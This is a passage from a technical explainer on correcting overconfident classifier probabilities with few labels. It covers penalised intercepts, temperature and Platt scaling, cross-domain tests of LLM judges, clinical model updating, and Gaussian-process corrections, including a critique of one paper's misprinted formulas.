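and the corrected confidence is $S(2.20-1.09) = 0.75$ instead of 0.70. (Minimising the penalised loss exactly gives −1.08 and the same confidence to two decimals.) A beta prior with a strength of about 7 labels would give the same answer. A standard deviation of 0.5 would give 0.83, and one of 2 would give 0.72. If all 20 predictions had been correct, the unpenalised fit would have raised the confidence to 1, while the prior with standard deviation 1 would have stopped it at 0.96.

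Unlike the beta update, this correction applies to every prediction, including those at confidence levels where the user has no labels. This saves labels if the error follows the assumed pattern. A shift of −1.09 and a temperature of 1.98 both lower a confidence of 0.9 to 0.75, but the shift lowers 0.99 to 0.97 and 0.6 to 0.34, while the temperature lowers them to 0.91 and 0.55. The user cannot tell which correction is right from twenty labels at a single confidence, so the labels should be spread over the scale.

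Earlier deployments can supply the prior's standard deviation. For the five hospitals in the empirical Bayes example, the shifts that correct a stated confidence of 0.9 range from −0.21 to −1.35. With sampling noise removed, their typical size is about 0.8, so a standard deviation of 1 would have been a reasonable choice there.

### What an extra parameter costs

Every fitted parameter adds error. For an unpenalised fit with $d$ parameters and $n$ labels, the expected log loss on new examples is about $d/(2n)$ above that of the best possible values. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, use this to work out when a larger correction pays. If a correction with $d_u$ parameters could at best improve the log loss by $\delta$ over one with $d_s$ parameters, it wins once the number of labels exceeds

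$$n^* = \frac{d_u - d_s}{2\delta}.$$

Estimation error from fitting an intercept thus adds about 0.025 nats to the expected log loss with 20 labels and 0.0025 with 200. If the stated confidence is 0.9 and the accuracy is 0.7, correcting the confidence lowers the loss by 0.154 nats, far more than the estimation error adds. If the stated confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is still 0.7, the correction lowers the loss by only 0.0064 nats, and an unpenalised intercept needs about 78 labels before this gain offsets the estimation error.

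Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off on language models that predict the star rating of an Amazon review or the sentiment of a video transcript. Their own correction has five parameters, with normal priors centred near "no change", and they combine several versions of it with standard corrections. The table gives the log loss of a seven-billion-parameter model on reviews of beauty products, which have five possible ratings.

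| Correction | Fitted parameters | 20 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.052 | 2.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.766 | 0.743 |
| Vector scaling | 10 | 0.953 | 0.593 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 30 | 1.181 | 0.539 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5, combined with others | 0.596 | 0.541 |

Vector scaling fits a slope and an intercept for each class, and Dirichlet calibration also lets each class's probability affect the others. Temperature scaling beat both on all four datasets with 20 labels but lost to both with 200. The five-parameter correction had the lowest log loss in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels. With ten labels or fewer, averaging over the whole posterior instead of using only its most probable point improved the log loss by up to 0.134 nats, but this advantage disappeared by 100 labels. Learning the prior from other datasets improved the log loss by a further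 0.017 nats with five labels on the Amazon reviews. These results support using strong assumptions and priors when labels are few. However, every method compared except temperature scaling can also change the predicted rating, which is a different task from correcting the confidence of a fixed prediction.

Temperature scaling does not always beat Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports settings in which temperature scaling raised expected calibration error by up to 0.18, while Platt scaling was competitive in every setting. It concludes that restricting the correction to one parameter is usually unnecessary, since Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case. That reasoning ignores the error from estimating a second parameter, which matters most with a few dozen labels. A penalised intercept is a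 sensible compromise because it stays near zero unless the labelled data support a different value.

### Sixteen labels from the deployment domain

Afrin and Shihab directly compared labels from the deployment domain with labels from elsewhere. They studied language models used as judges, each of which receives a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and outputs a probability that the other model's answer is correct. The answers came from eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and computer code, with 40 from each.

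For each judge, they paired a source domain, which stands in for the training domain here, with a deployment domain. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains gave 448 transfers. They fitted the ordinary corrections on 24 labelled answers from the source domain and, for comparison, fitted the same formulas on 16 labelled answers from the deployment domain. They tested both sets of corrections on the other 24 answers from the deployment domain. In the table, harm means a worse Brier score than the judge's original confidence had.

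| Correction | Labels from | Change in Brier score (95% interval) | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Deployment domain | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 9% |
| Platt | Deployment domain | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 12% |
| Temperature | Seven other domains | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 17% |
| Temperature | Training domain | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 13% |
| Platt | Training domain | −0.052 (−0.149 to +0.005) | 34% |
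| Label-shift correction | Training domain, plus unlabelled answers | +0.023 (−0.050 to +0.088) | 49% |

Sixteen labels from the deployment domain gave better results than 24 from another domain, and Platt scaling improved the most. In a fifth of the training-domain fits, its slope was almost zero, so it gave nearly every answer the same confidence, close to the accuracy in that domain. That confidence can be far from the accuracy in another domain, whereas temperature scaling can only move a confidence towards or away from 0.5.

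The original confidences had an average Brier score of 0.414. Stating 0.5 for every answer would have improved it by 0.164, to 0.25. Temperature scaling did only slightly better than this baseline with deployment labels, and did worse than the baseline with training-domain labels. Most of the gain probably came from pulling extreme confidences towards the middle, so a classifier that is only mildly overconfident has much less to gain.

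The 448 transfers also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A correction fitted on deployment labels does not depend on the source domain, so only 64 of its 448 results are distinct, and the 9% harm rate represents six combinations of judge and domain. Each test used 24 answers, and the 95% interval for the harm rate is 0 to 24%. In two domains the labels were rough because they were based on word overlap with a reference text, with a small language model used to decide borderline cases. The main result still held when Afrin and Shihab repeated the study with answers from a second model (−0.155 and 5% harmed, compared with −0.058 and 24% for training-domain Platt) and when they split the answers in ten different ways.

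Training-domain labels were less useful for better judges. For four larger models, whose original Brier score was 0.299, training-domain Platt scaling harmed 55% of transfers and worsened the score by 0.018 on average, while Platt scaling with 16 deployment labels improved it by 0.118. Afrin and Shihab did not test a penalty for moving away from the original confidence, so their study shows the value of deployment labels but not how much such a prior would have added.

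### Two ways to avoid fitting on deployment labels

Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.362 in these transfers with or without importance weighting. To check whether their implementation was at fault, Afrin and Shihab used the judges' real scores to construct artificial shifts with known causes.

| Shift | Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
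| Inputs only, built so that weighting matters | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Inputs only, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Class frequencies only | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Labels reversed for the same inputs | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first row, weighting recovered nearly all the possible improvement, so the method worked when its assumptions held. The real domains overlapped too little for weighting to help. The effective sample size there was 23.9 out of 24 because the weights were nearly equal, which means the weighting changed almost nothing. In the third row, the correction adjusts for class frequencies instead of weighting inputs.

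The other idea was to spend the labels on a test that rejects a bad correction instead of fitting a new one. Calibration error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Write $\text{acc}$ for the observed accuracy and $\text{conf}$ for the average corrected confidence in each domain. With 95% probability, the calibration error in the deployment domain is then at least

$$|\text{acc}_{\text{dep}} - \text{acc}_{\text{train}}| - |\text{conf}_{\text{dep}} - \text{conf}_{\text{train}}| - |\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{conf}_{\text{train}}| - 4\varepsilon_{\text{train}} - 2\varepsilon_{\text{dep}},$$

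where $\varepsilon$ is a margin for sampling error. If this bound exceeds a chosen tolerance, the user has a certificate that the correction fails. A lower value does not certify that the correction is good.

For the six corrections they tested, the margin is 0.44 with 16 labels. The last two terms subtract about 2.7 from quantities that never exceed 1, so the test can't reject anything. With 1,024 labels from each domain, the two terms still subtract 0.33, and in simulations the certificate detected only 13% of the corrections whose calibration error exceeded 0.10. Part of this weakness comes from using the training domain in the bound. Comparing average confidence with accuracy in the deployment domain alone gives the bound $|\text{acc}_{\text{dep}} - \text{conf}_{\text{dep}}| - 2\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$, which is never lower and subtracts only 0.11 at 1,024 labels. With 16 labels, though,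 this bound is just as useless, and the labels are better used to fit a temperature.

### Better scores and worse decisions

A better Brier score does not guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab decided in advance to accept an answer when its confidence was at least 0.5 and to assign a penalty of 0.5 to each rejected answer. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven domains raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many confidences below the threshold and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%.

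The correction in this result used no labels from the deployment domain. A strictly increasing correction cannot raise the expected cost if it is calibrated where the user applies it and the threshold matches the actual costs, so one of those conditions must have failed. Temperature scaling would not have changed this rule's decisions, because it never moves a confidence across 0.5, even if it changes the Brier score. It would change decisions at a break-even threshold of 0.8. A user should therefore check a correction near the threshold that matters, as well as its overall score.

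### Updating risk models in medicine

Medicine has used these corrections for much longer than machine learning. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to David Cox, who used the slope in 1958 to test whether probabilities "vary too much" or not enough. Guo and colleagues made the method popular for neural networks in 2017.

A clinical prediction model typically computes a weighted sum of a patient's measurements and converts it into a risk. At a new hospital, statisticians can re-estimate the intercept, re-estimate the intercept and a common slope, or refit every weight. The first two correspond to the intercept-only and Platt corrections, and refitting every weight resembles fine-tuning. The intercept shifts the log-odds of an outcome, such as disease, instead of the log-odds of being correct. Changing it can therefore make the label-shift correction described earlier. To multiply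 the odds of disease by six, statisticians add $\log 6 = 1.79$ to the intercept.

In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004) updated a model that predicts death after a heart attack, using samples of 200 to 10,000 patients. They preferred updates with few parameters, and recommended refitting only with large samples and a penalty that shrinks the new weights towards the recalibrated ones.

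*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposes using significance tests to choose how much of a model to update. The procedure compares the refitted model first with the original, then with a version that updates only the intercept, and then with one that updates both intercept and slope. It selects the first of these simpler models that refitting does not significantly beat.

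Vergouwe and colleagues' first example was a model that predicts which prostate cancers are harmless. It was developed on clinical patients, 20% of whom had harmless tumours, and applied to 278 men from a screening programme, where the figure was 49%. The best intercept shift was 2.58 and the slope was 1.01, so the model's predictions were far too low but otherwise well spaced. The procedure selected the intercept update. Refitting all seven weights produced risks that were too extreme for new patients, with a slope of 0.86 after correction for overfitting, and 0.76 with only the first 100 men. A change in outcome frequency is a poor guide to the size of the correction. In another example, deaths after brain injury rose from 24% to 34%, but the model needed no intercept shift because the patients' measurements already accounted for the difference.

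Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested repeated updates on 10,948 American lung transplants in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They fitted a model on earlier patients to predict death within a year. They then updated it 24 times, each time on one quarter's patients, and tested it on the next quarter's. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The table also gives the ranking score, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

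| Update | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score, quarterly updates | Ranking score, quarterly updates | Brier score, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.114 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.114 |
| Closed testing | varies | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.114 |
| Refit everything | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.114 |

Refitting on one quarter's data cancelled the benefit of using newer patients. Refitting caught up only when each update used two years of data, roughly 3,600 patients. The closed testing procedure did worse than always updating the intercept because it sometimes missed a needed change and sometimes selected refitting with too little data. The differences are all small because the measurements predict death poorly. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115.

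A significance test can also favour refitting when the benefit is negligible. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, applied the procedure to a model with three possible pregnancy outcomes. With 1,422 women, the procedure selected refitting, although recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.158 and refitting only to 0.157. A penalty avoids this all-or-nothing choice by letting the correction grow gradually as labels accumulate. In simulations by Vergouwe and colleagues where the prostate model needed no update, shrinking the refitted weights cut their mean squared error from 8.0 to 0.4.

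### Why a rising curve cannot separate right from wrong

A strictly increasing correction keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, so a correct prediction ranked below a wrong one stays below it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one therefore stays the same. For their judges it was 0.611, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and temperature scaling left it unchanged in every version.

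A strictly increasing correction can improve the reliability term of the Brier score but leaves the resolution term unchanged, because predictions with equal confidence still have equal confidence afterward. In the X-ray example, it can lower 0.9 to 0.7, but it makes the same change for images from both kinds of machine. If the user can review only half the images, the correction doesn't change which half they should review.

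Temperature scaling on raw scores is a partial exception when there are more than two classes, because it also uses the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose two predictions both have confidence 0.6, with the remaining probability split 0.2 and 0.2 in the first and 0.39 and 0.01 in the second. A temperature of 2 lowers the first to 0.46 and the second to 0.52. Temperature scaling can therefore change the ranking, but a single number fitted to all the labels can't represent which kinds of input the classifier gets wrong.

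Retraining can improve the ranking if there are enough labels. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) studied text classifiers moved to posts from Reddit and Twitter and fitted temperatures on 625 and 286 labelled posts. Retraining on labels from the new platform restored the classifiers' ability to tell the classes apart much better than recalibration did, but it also changes their predictions.

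A correction can improve resolution without changing the predictions only if it depends on the input. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) divides the inputs into clusters and fits separate parameters $\theta_k$ for each cluster $k$, with a penalty proportional to $\|\theta_k - \theta_0\|^2$ that pulls them towards the parameters $\theta_0$ fitted to all the data. A cluster's correction therefore stays close to the common one unless the cluster has enough labels to support a different one. The method still uses the same parameters for every input in a cluster, and clusters share information only through $\theta_0$, even when they are similar.

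## Correcting confidence input by input with a Gaussian process

Clustered calibration gives every input in a cluster the same correction, so two similar images on opposite sides of a cluster boundary can receive very different corrections. Li and colleagues instead let the correction vary from one input to the next. Each label changes the confidence of the nearest inputs strongly and that of distant inputs hardly at all. They model the correction with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It is defined by a mean function and a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are.

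### A function of corrections

The method looks for a correction $h(x)$ to add to the stated confidence $c(x)$ of each input. Checking a prediction shows its correctness $a(x)$, which is 1 or 0, and so supplies one observed value of the correction:

$$h(x) = a(x) - c(x).$$

A wrong prediction with a stated confidence of 0.95 gives −0.95, and a right one gives +0.05.

Before seeing any labels, Li and colleagues assume that the corrections at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The best guess for every correction is then zero, so the stated confidence is the starting point, as in the beta update. The kernel sets the covariance between the corrections at two inputs:

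$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the inputs' feature vectors from the last hidden layer, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The kernel equals 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Li and colleagues measure distance between features because it is hard to say how the correctness of two predictions depends on the pixel distance between their inputs. They argue that a network can extract useful features in a new domain even if it classifies badly there.

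Suppose the user has labelled $n$ inputs. Let the vector $\mathbf h$ hold their observed corrections, the matrix $K$ the kernel values between every pair of them, and the vector $\mathbf k_*$ the kernel values between each of them and a new input $x$. Conditioning the joint normal distribution on the observed corrections gives a normal distribution for $h(x)$, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf k_*^\top K^{-1}\mathbf h, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \mathbf k_*^\top K^{-1}\mathbf k_*.$$

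The mean is a weighted sum of the observed corrections. The factor $K^{-1}$ prevents double counting, so two labels in nearly the same place share the weight that one of them would have had alone. The variance is 1 far from all labels and shrinks closer to them. It depends only on where the labels are, so a label reduces it equally whether the prediction was right or wrong.

The sum $m(x) = c(x) + \mu(x)$ can fall outside the range of a probability. If the user finds that a prediction with confidence 0.6 is correct, the observed correction is +0.4, and a neighbour one length scale away with a confidence of 0.95 would rise to 1.19. Li and colleagues therefore cut the normal distribution off at 0 and 1, rescale the rest to a total probability of 1, and report the mean of this truncated distribution. The standard formula for that mean is

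$$\hat c = m + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\alpha)-\varphi(\beta)}{\Phi(\beta)-\Phi(\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{0-m}{\sigma}, \quad \beta = \frac{1-m}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

### One labelled mistake and its neighbour

Take a length scale of 1. The user labels one prediction with a stated confidence of 0.95 and finds that it is wrong. A second input, also with a confidence of 0.95, lies at distance 1 in feature space. The kernel value between them is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$, and $K$ is the single number 1, so

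$$\mu = 0.607 \times (-0.95) = -0.576, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - 0.607^2 = 0.632.$$

The neighbour's confidence falls to $0.95 - 0.576 = 0.37$ before truncation, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Truncation removes the parts of this normal distribution below 0 and above 1. More of it lies below 0 than above 1, so the mean rises to 0.48.

The table shows the same calculation for other distances, and for a labelled prediction that is correct. Every input in the table has a stated confidence of 0.95.

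| Distance from the labelled input | Near a mistake: before truncation | Near a mistake: reported | Near a correct prediction: before truncation | Near a correct prediction: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Very far | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Before truncation, the values look sensible, since a mistake lowers confidence nearby and leaves it unchanged far away. After truncation, however, the reported confidence for a prediction far from any label drops from 0.95 to 0.54, although there is no evidence against it. Even one length scale from a correct prediction, the reported confidence is only 0.56.

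### One process per cluster

Li and colleagues found that deployment data form a fairly small number of clusters in feature space, usually tens, and that correctness is much more strongly correlated within a cluster than between clusters. They therefore run a separate Gaussian process in each one. The whole method works as follows:

1. Run the network on all the unlabelled deployment examples and record the features and the confidence of each.
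2. Divide the examples into clusters with the K-medoids method, which uses an actual example as the centre of each cluster.
3. Label every centre and start one Gaussian process per cluster.
4. Label further examples one at a time, by a rule that favours uncertain inputs near the break-even threshold, and update the process of the cluster concerned.
5. For a new input, find its cluster, calculate $m$ and $\sigma$ from the labels there, and report the truncated mean.

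Clustering saves computation, because the time to invert $K$ grows roughly with the cube of the number of labels. Splitting 500 labels evenly among 20 clusters makes the work about 400 times smaller. Each cluster can also have its own length scale.

But clustering brings back the boundaries, and two almost identical images on either side of one share no information. Clustering also leaves few labels per cluster when the budget is small. With 48 labels and 20 clusters, the average cluster has 2.4 labels, one of which goes to its centre.

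The separate processes are also slow to learn a shared error. If the stated confidence is 0.2 too high everywhere, each process must estimate this from its own labels, and inputs far from those labels remain uncorrected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that temperature scaling can match or slightly beat their method when the error is systematic, for example when the only change is that part of each image is missing. A user can avoid most of this problem by first fitting a penalised intercept to all the labels, then using the Gaussian process to correct the remaining errors.

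The length scale is a setting of the method, although the paper describes the number of clusters as the only one. On how to choose the length scale, the paper says only that the distribution of the original confidence can guide the choice. A very long length scale gives every input in a cluster nearly the same correction, and a very short one limits each label's effect to the labelled input.

### Errors have to lie near errors

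The method rests on a premise that Li and colleagues call locality: a prediction is more likely to be wrong if it lies near a wrong prediction in feature space, and more likely to be right if it lies near a right one. (Strictly, the formulas require neighbours to need similar corrections. This is almost the same thing, because confidence is a continuous function of the features and close neighbours therefore have similar confidence.)

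Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss on ImageNet-R, meaning that accuracy differed between regions of feature space, which supports locality. An input-by-input correction can help here because it can use the features to identify where the shift lowered accuracy.

In the X-ray example, locality holds if images from portable machines lie apart from images from fixed ones in feature space. But training favours features that separate diagnoses, so the last layer may discard a difference in contrast or sharpness between the machines that still affects accuracy. Images from both machines then mix, and a labelled mistake on a portable image also lowers the confidence of nearby fixed-machine images. Any correction based on those features can at best give both kinds of image a confidence of 0.7, their average accuracy.

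The method can also fail when labelling changes. In the clinic that labels skin lesions only by biopsy, a benign lesion that looks malignant has the same features as a malignant one, so right and wrong predictions are close together in feature space. Pearce and colleagues described another possible failure, in which unfamiliar inputs are mapped close to familiar ones. A label confirming the network's prediction on a familiar image would then raise confidence on a nearby unfamiliar image that the network cannot classify.

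High-dimensional features are a further difficulty. According to *Gaussian Processes*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, these models lose efficiency beyond a few dozen features. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, one of the networks in Li and colleagues' tests, has 2,048 features. If those features were independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the distance between two random inputs would be about 64, with a standard deviation of only about 1. All inputs would then be almost the same distance from one another, and none would have close neighbours. Real features are strongly correlated and form clusters, so the problem is milder in practice, but how much milder depends on the network and the data.

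### What goes wrong in the printed formulas

In the paper, the two terms in the denominator of the truncated mean are in the wrong order, which reverses the sign of the adjustment. As printed, the formula would lower the neighbour's value in the example from 0.37 to 0.26 and raise a confidence of 0.95 far from any label to 1.36, which is not a valid probability. The formula for the truncated variance has the terms in the right order, so the order in the mean is probably a misprint. The paper also defines $\sigma$ as a variance but then uses it as a standard deviation, though both readings give 0.48 in the neighbour example.

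A less obvious slip affects the results more. The paper says it will report the mode of the distribution, its most probable value, but gives the formula for the mean. The mode of a normal distribution truncated to the range from 0 to 1 is $m$ if $m$ lies in that range, and otherwise the nearer limit. For an input far from any labelled one, reporting the mode keeps the confidence at 0.95, while reporting the mean lowers it to 0.54.

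The kernel's unit variance causes that drop. Far from any label, the method as printed describes the probability of being right by a normal distribution with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 1, cut off at 0 and 1. The distribution is nearly flat between those limits, so its mean after the cutoff is close to one half. A stated confidence of 0.99 also becomes 0.54, and 0.6 becomes 0.51. Every stated confidence from 0 to 1 is moved to between 0.46 and 0.54.

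The prior is therefore much weaker than the zero-mean process makes it appear. The reported confidences start close to 0.5, rather than at the classifier's original confidences, and keep only the order of the originals. At a break-even threshold of 0.8, a user with a single label in a cluster would act only on inputs within about a quarter of a length scale of the labeled input, and only if the label confirmed the prediction.

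These calculations are based on the printed formulas. Li and colleagues' released program, Op-QA, may scale the kernel differently or report the mode, so their test results may not come from a prior this weak.

A unit variance is also larger than the true correction can have. For a stated confidence $c$, the correction lies between $-c$ and $1-c$. If its average is zero, its variance is at most $c(1-c)$, which it reaches when the classifier is always right on a share $c$ of the inputs and always wrong on the rest. At a confidence of 0.95 this limit is 0.0475, so the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.22.

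The formulas also leave out noise. They treat correctness as an exact observation of the probability of being right, yet a prediction with a true probability of 0.9 still fails one time in ten. After such a failure, the method as printed sets that input's confidence to 0 with no remaining uncertainty. The scikit-learn manual lists interpolation, where the fitted function passes through every data point, as an advantage of Gaussian processes. Interpolation suits precise measurements of a smooth quantity, but each observation of correctness is either 0 or 1.

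Suppose two labelled inputs, both with a confidence of 0.95, lie a tenth of a length scale apart, and the classifier was wrong on the first and right on the second. The fitted correction must rise from −0.95 at the first to +0.05 at the second, and it keeps rising beyond the second. An input another tenth of a length scale beyond the second gets $m = 1.99$ and a reported confidence of 1.00. An input a tenth of a length scale from the first, in the opposite direction, gets $m = -0.98$ and a reported confidence of 0.00. The reported confidences are at opposite extremes even though all four inputs are almost identical and the only evidence about them is one right prediction and one wrong one.

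### Adding noise and reducing the prior variance

The standard remedy is to assume that each observed correction equals the true one plus random noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, and to multiply the kernel by an adjustable prior variance $\sigma_f^2$. The mean becomes

$$\mu(x) = \sigma_f^2\,\mathbf k_*^\top\big(\sigma_f^2 K + \sigma_n^2 I\big)^{-1}\mathbf h,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. To see what this does, imagine that $r$ labelled inputs all have the same features and the same stated confidence $s$, and that the classifier is right on a share $\text{acc}$ of them. The corrected confidence there, before truncation, is

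$$s + \frac{r}{r + \sigma_n^2/\sigma_f^2}\,(\text{acc} - s) = \frac{N_0 s + r\,\text{acc}}{N_0 + r}, \qquad N_0 = \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

This is the beta update, with prior strength $N_0$ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. A single correctness value has noise variance $\theta(1-\theta)$ when the true accuracy is $\theta$, and the prior variance represents the typical squared error $b^2$ of the stated confidence. Their ratio, $\theta(1-\theta)/b^2$, is the best prior strength found earlier. The printed formulas have no noise term, so $N_0 = 0$ and the stated confidence has no weight at a labelled input.

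Neither remedy is adequate alone. The table again covers the neighbour at distance 1 from a labelled mistake. It uses a noise variance of 0.2, which suits an accuracy of about 0.7, and a prior variance of 0.04, which corresponds to typical errors of 0.2.

| Prior variance | Noise variance | Prior strength $N_0$ | Neighbour before truncation | Neighbour reported | Far from any label, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
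| 1 (as printed) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Without noise, the prior variance cancels out of the mean, so reducing it leaves the neighbour at 0.37 before truncation, however much the user trusts the classifier. With noise but a prior variance of 1, the stated confidence has only a fifth of the weight of one label. Adding noise and reducing the prior variance together let one mistake lower the neighbour's confidence slightly, as one label should. Far from any label, truncation still reduces 0.95 to 0.82, because the range from 0 to 1 leaves far more room for errors of 0.2 below 0.95 than above it. Reporting $m$ itself, limited to that range, would keep the stated confidence of 0.95 for these inputs.

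A noise variance twice the prior variance gives the Gaussian process a prior strength of 2. In the X-ray example, beta updates with the same strength gave 0.73 when all images were updated together, and 0.97 for fixed machines and 0.54 for portable ones when the two were updated separately. The Gaussian process connects these two ways of updating. We assume for simplicity that all images from one kind of machine have the same features. The distance between the two kinds then determines how much labels from one affect the corrected confidence for the other. The table gives the corrected confidences for the same ten labels, before truncation.

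| Distance between the two kinds of image | Fixed machines | Portable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 length scale | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Very far | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The method works without a record of which machine took which picture, provided the features separate the two machines' pictures. This is its main advantage over the beta update, which needs the groups in advance.

### A latent process with a binary outcome

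Truncation is necessary only because the method adds a normally distributed correction to a probability. The Gaussian process can instead work on an unbounded scale, with the result converted into a probability afterwards. Statisticians call such a process latent because its values are not observed directly.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, built a correction of this kind for classifiers with any number of classes. A single function $g$ transforms the score $z_k$ of every class, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities:

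$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{g(z_k)}}{\sum_j e^{g(z_j)}}.$$

The prior mean of $g$ is $\ln z$ if the scores are probabilities and $z$ if they are raw scores. With either choice, leaving $g$ at its prior mean reproduces the classifier's probabilities, so the starting assumption is that the classifier is already calibrated. The likelihood of each label is the probability that the model gives to the true class, which suits outcomes that either happen or do not. With this likelihood, the posterior has no exact formula, so Wenger and colleagues approximate it by variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for a close match. They also summarise the data by a limited number of points to keep the calculation fast.

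However, their Gaussian process takes scores as input and ignores the features. Two images with identical class probabilities always receive the same correction, so the method cannot remove the input-specific error in the X-ray example. It resembles temperature scaling but is more flexible, and it was designed for labels held out from the training data. The predicted class is guaranteed to stay the same only if $g$ is increasing.

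Nothing prevents a user from combining the two ideas, with Li and colleagues' features as the input and a binary outcome for correctness:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = S\big(\text{logit}(c(x)) + g(z)\big), \qquad g \sim \text{Gaussian process with mean } 0.$$

This is the intercept correction from the parametric methods, except that the intercept can vary across feature space. With an extremely long length scale, $g$ is the same everywhere and the model reduces to the penalised intercept.

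In the neighbour example, we give $g$ a variance of 1, as in the worked example of the penalised intercept. After one labelled mistake at a confidence of 0.95, the most probable value of $g$ is −0.89 at that input and $0.607 \times (-0.89) = -0.54$ at the neighbour. The neighbour's confidence falls to $S(2.94 - 0.54) = 0.92$, and an input far from any label stays at 0.95. Averaging over the uncertainty in $g$, instead of using its most probable value, gives 0.89 for the neighbour and 0.93 for the distant input. A variance of 1 is therefore a reasonable prior on the log-odds scale, although it nearly erases the stated confidence when applied to the probability itself.

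The combined model is not necessarily better. It still relies on nearby inputs needing similar corrections, and one surprising label changes its estimates only a little. The classifier would have to make several mistakes in the same region before the model lowered the confidence of a badly overconfident group below a threshold of 0.8. A user who expects large errors can choose a larger variance.

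### Fitting the same correction on training data

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, fitted the same quantity, correctness minus stated confidence, to a different set of labels. Their method, RED, learns from the classifier's training data, including the validation set, and needs no labels from the deployment domain. It differs from operational calibration in several other ways:

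| | Operational calibration, as printed | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Deployment domain | Training domain |
| Similarity | Last-layer features | Raw inputs plus class probabilities |
| Noise term | None | Yes |
| Kernel settings | Length scale guided by the original confidence | Fitted to the data |
| Range of the result | Truncated to 0 to 1 | Unrestricted |
| Purpose | A probability of being correct | A score for spotting mistakes, with its uncertainty |

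RED adds two kernels, one for the raw inputs and one for the class probabilities, so two inputs count as similar if they match in either respect. The second kernel lets RED learn a correction that applies to all inputs with similar probabilities, whereas operational calibration has to estimate this shared error separately in every cluster.

Qiu and Miikkulainen choose the kernel settings by maximising the log marginal likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the observed corrections:

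$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbf h^\top(K_c+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf h \;-\; \tfrac12\log\lvert K_c+\sigma_n^2 I\rvert \;-\; \tfrac n2\log 2\pi,$$

where $K_c$ contains the values of the combined kernel. The first term favours settings under which the observed corrections are unsurprising, and the second penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost anything. This works well with thousands of training examples but is risky with a few dozen deployment labels. With labels far apart, only the sum $\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_n^2$ affects the result, so the data cannot separate a real local error from bad luck. That requires pairs of labelled neighbours, and a small budget spread over many clusters supplies few of them. Variances based on earlier deployments are a safer choice.

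Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with seven other scores, including raw confidence, on 125 public datasets, and also tried it on two large image networks. They report that it detected mistakes effectively, but the classifiers in these tests stayed in their training domains. If an image from a new domain resembles no training image, the raw-input kernel contributes no correction. The class-probability kernel may still apply one, but only the one that suited similar probabilities in the old domain. The variance can rise for unusual inputs, but it cannot show whether the prediction is right. Qiu and Miikkulainen explored using it to tell ordinary mistakes from unfamiliar or manipulated inputs.

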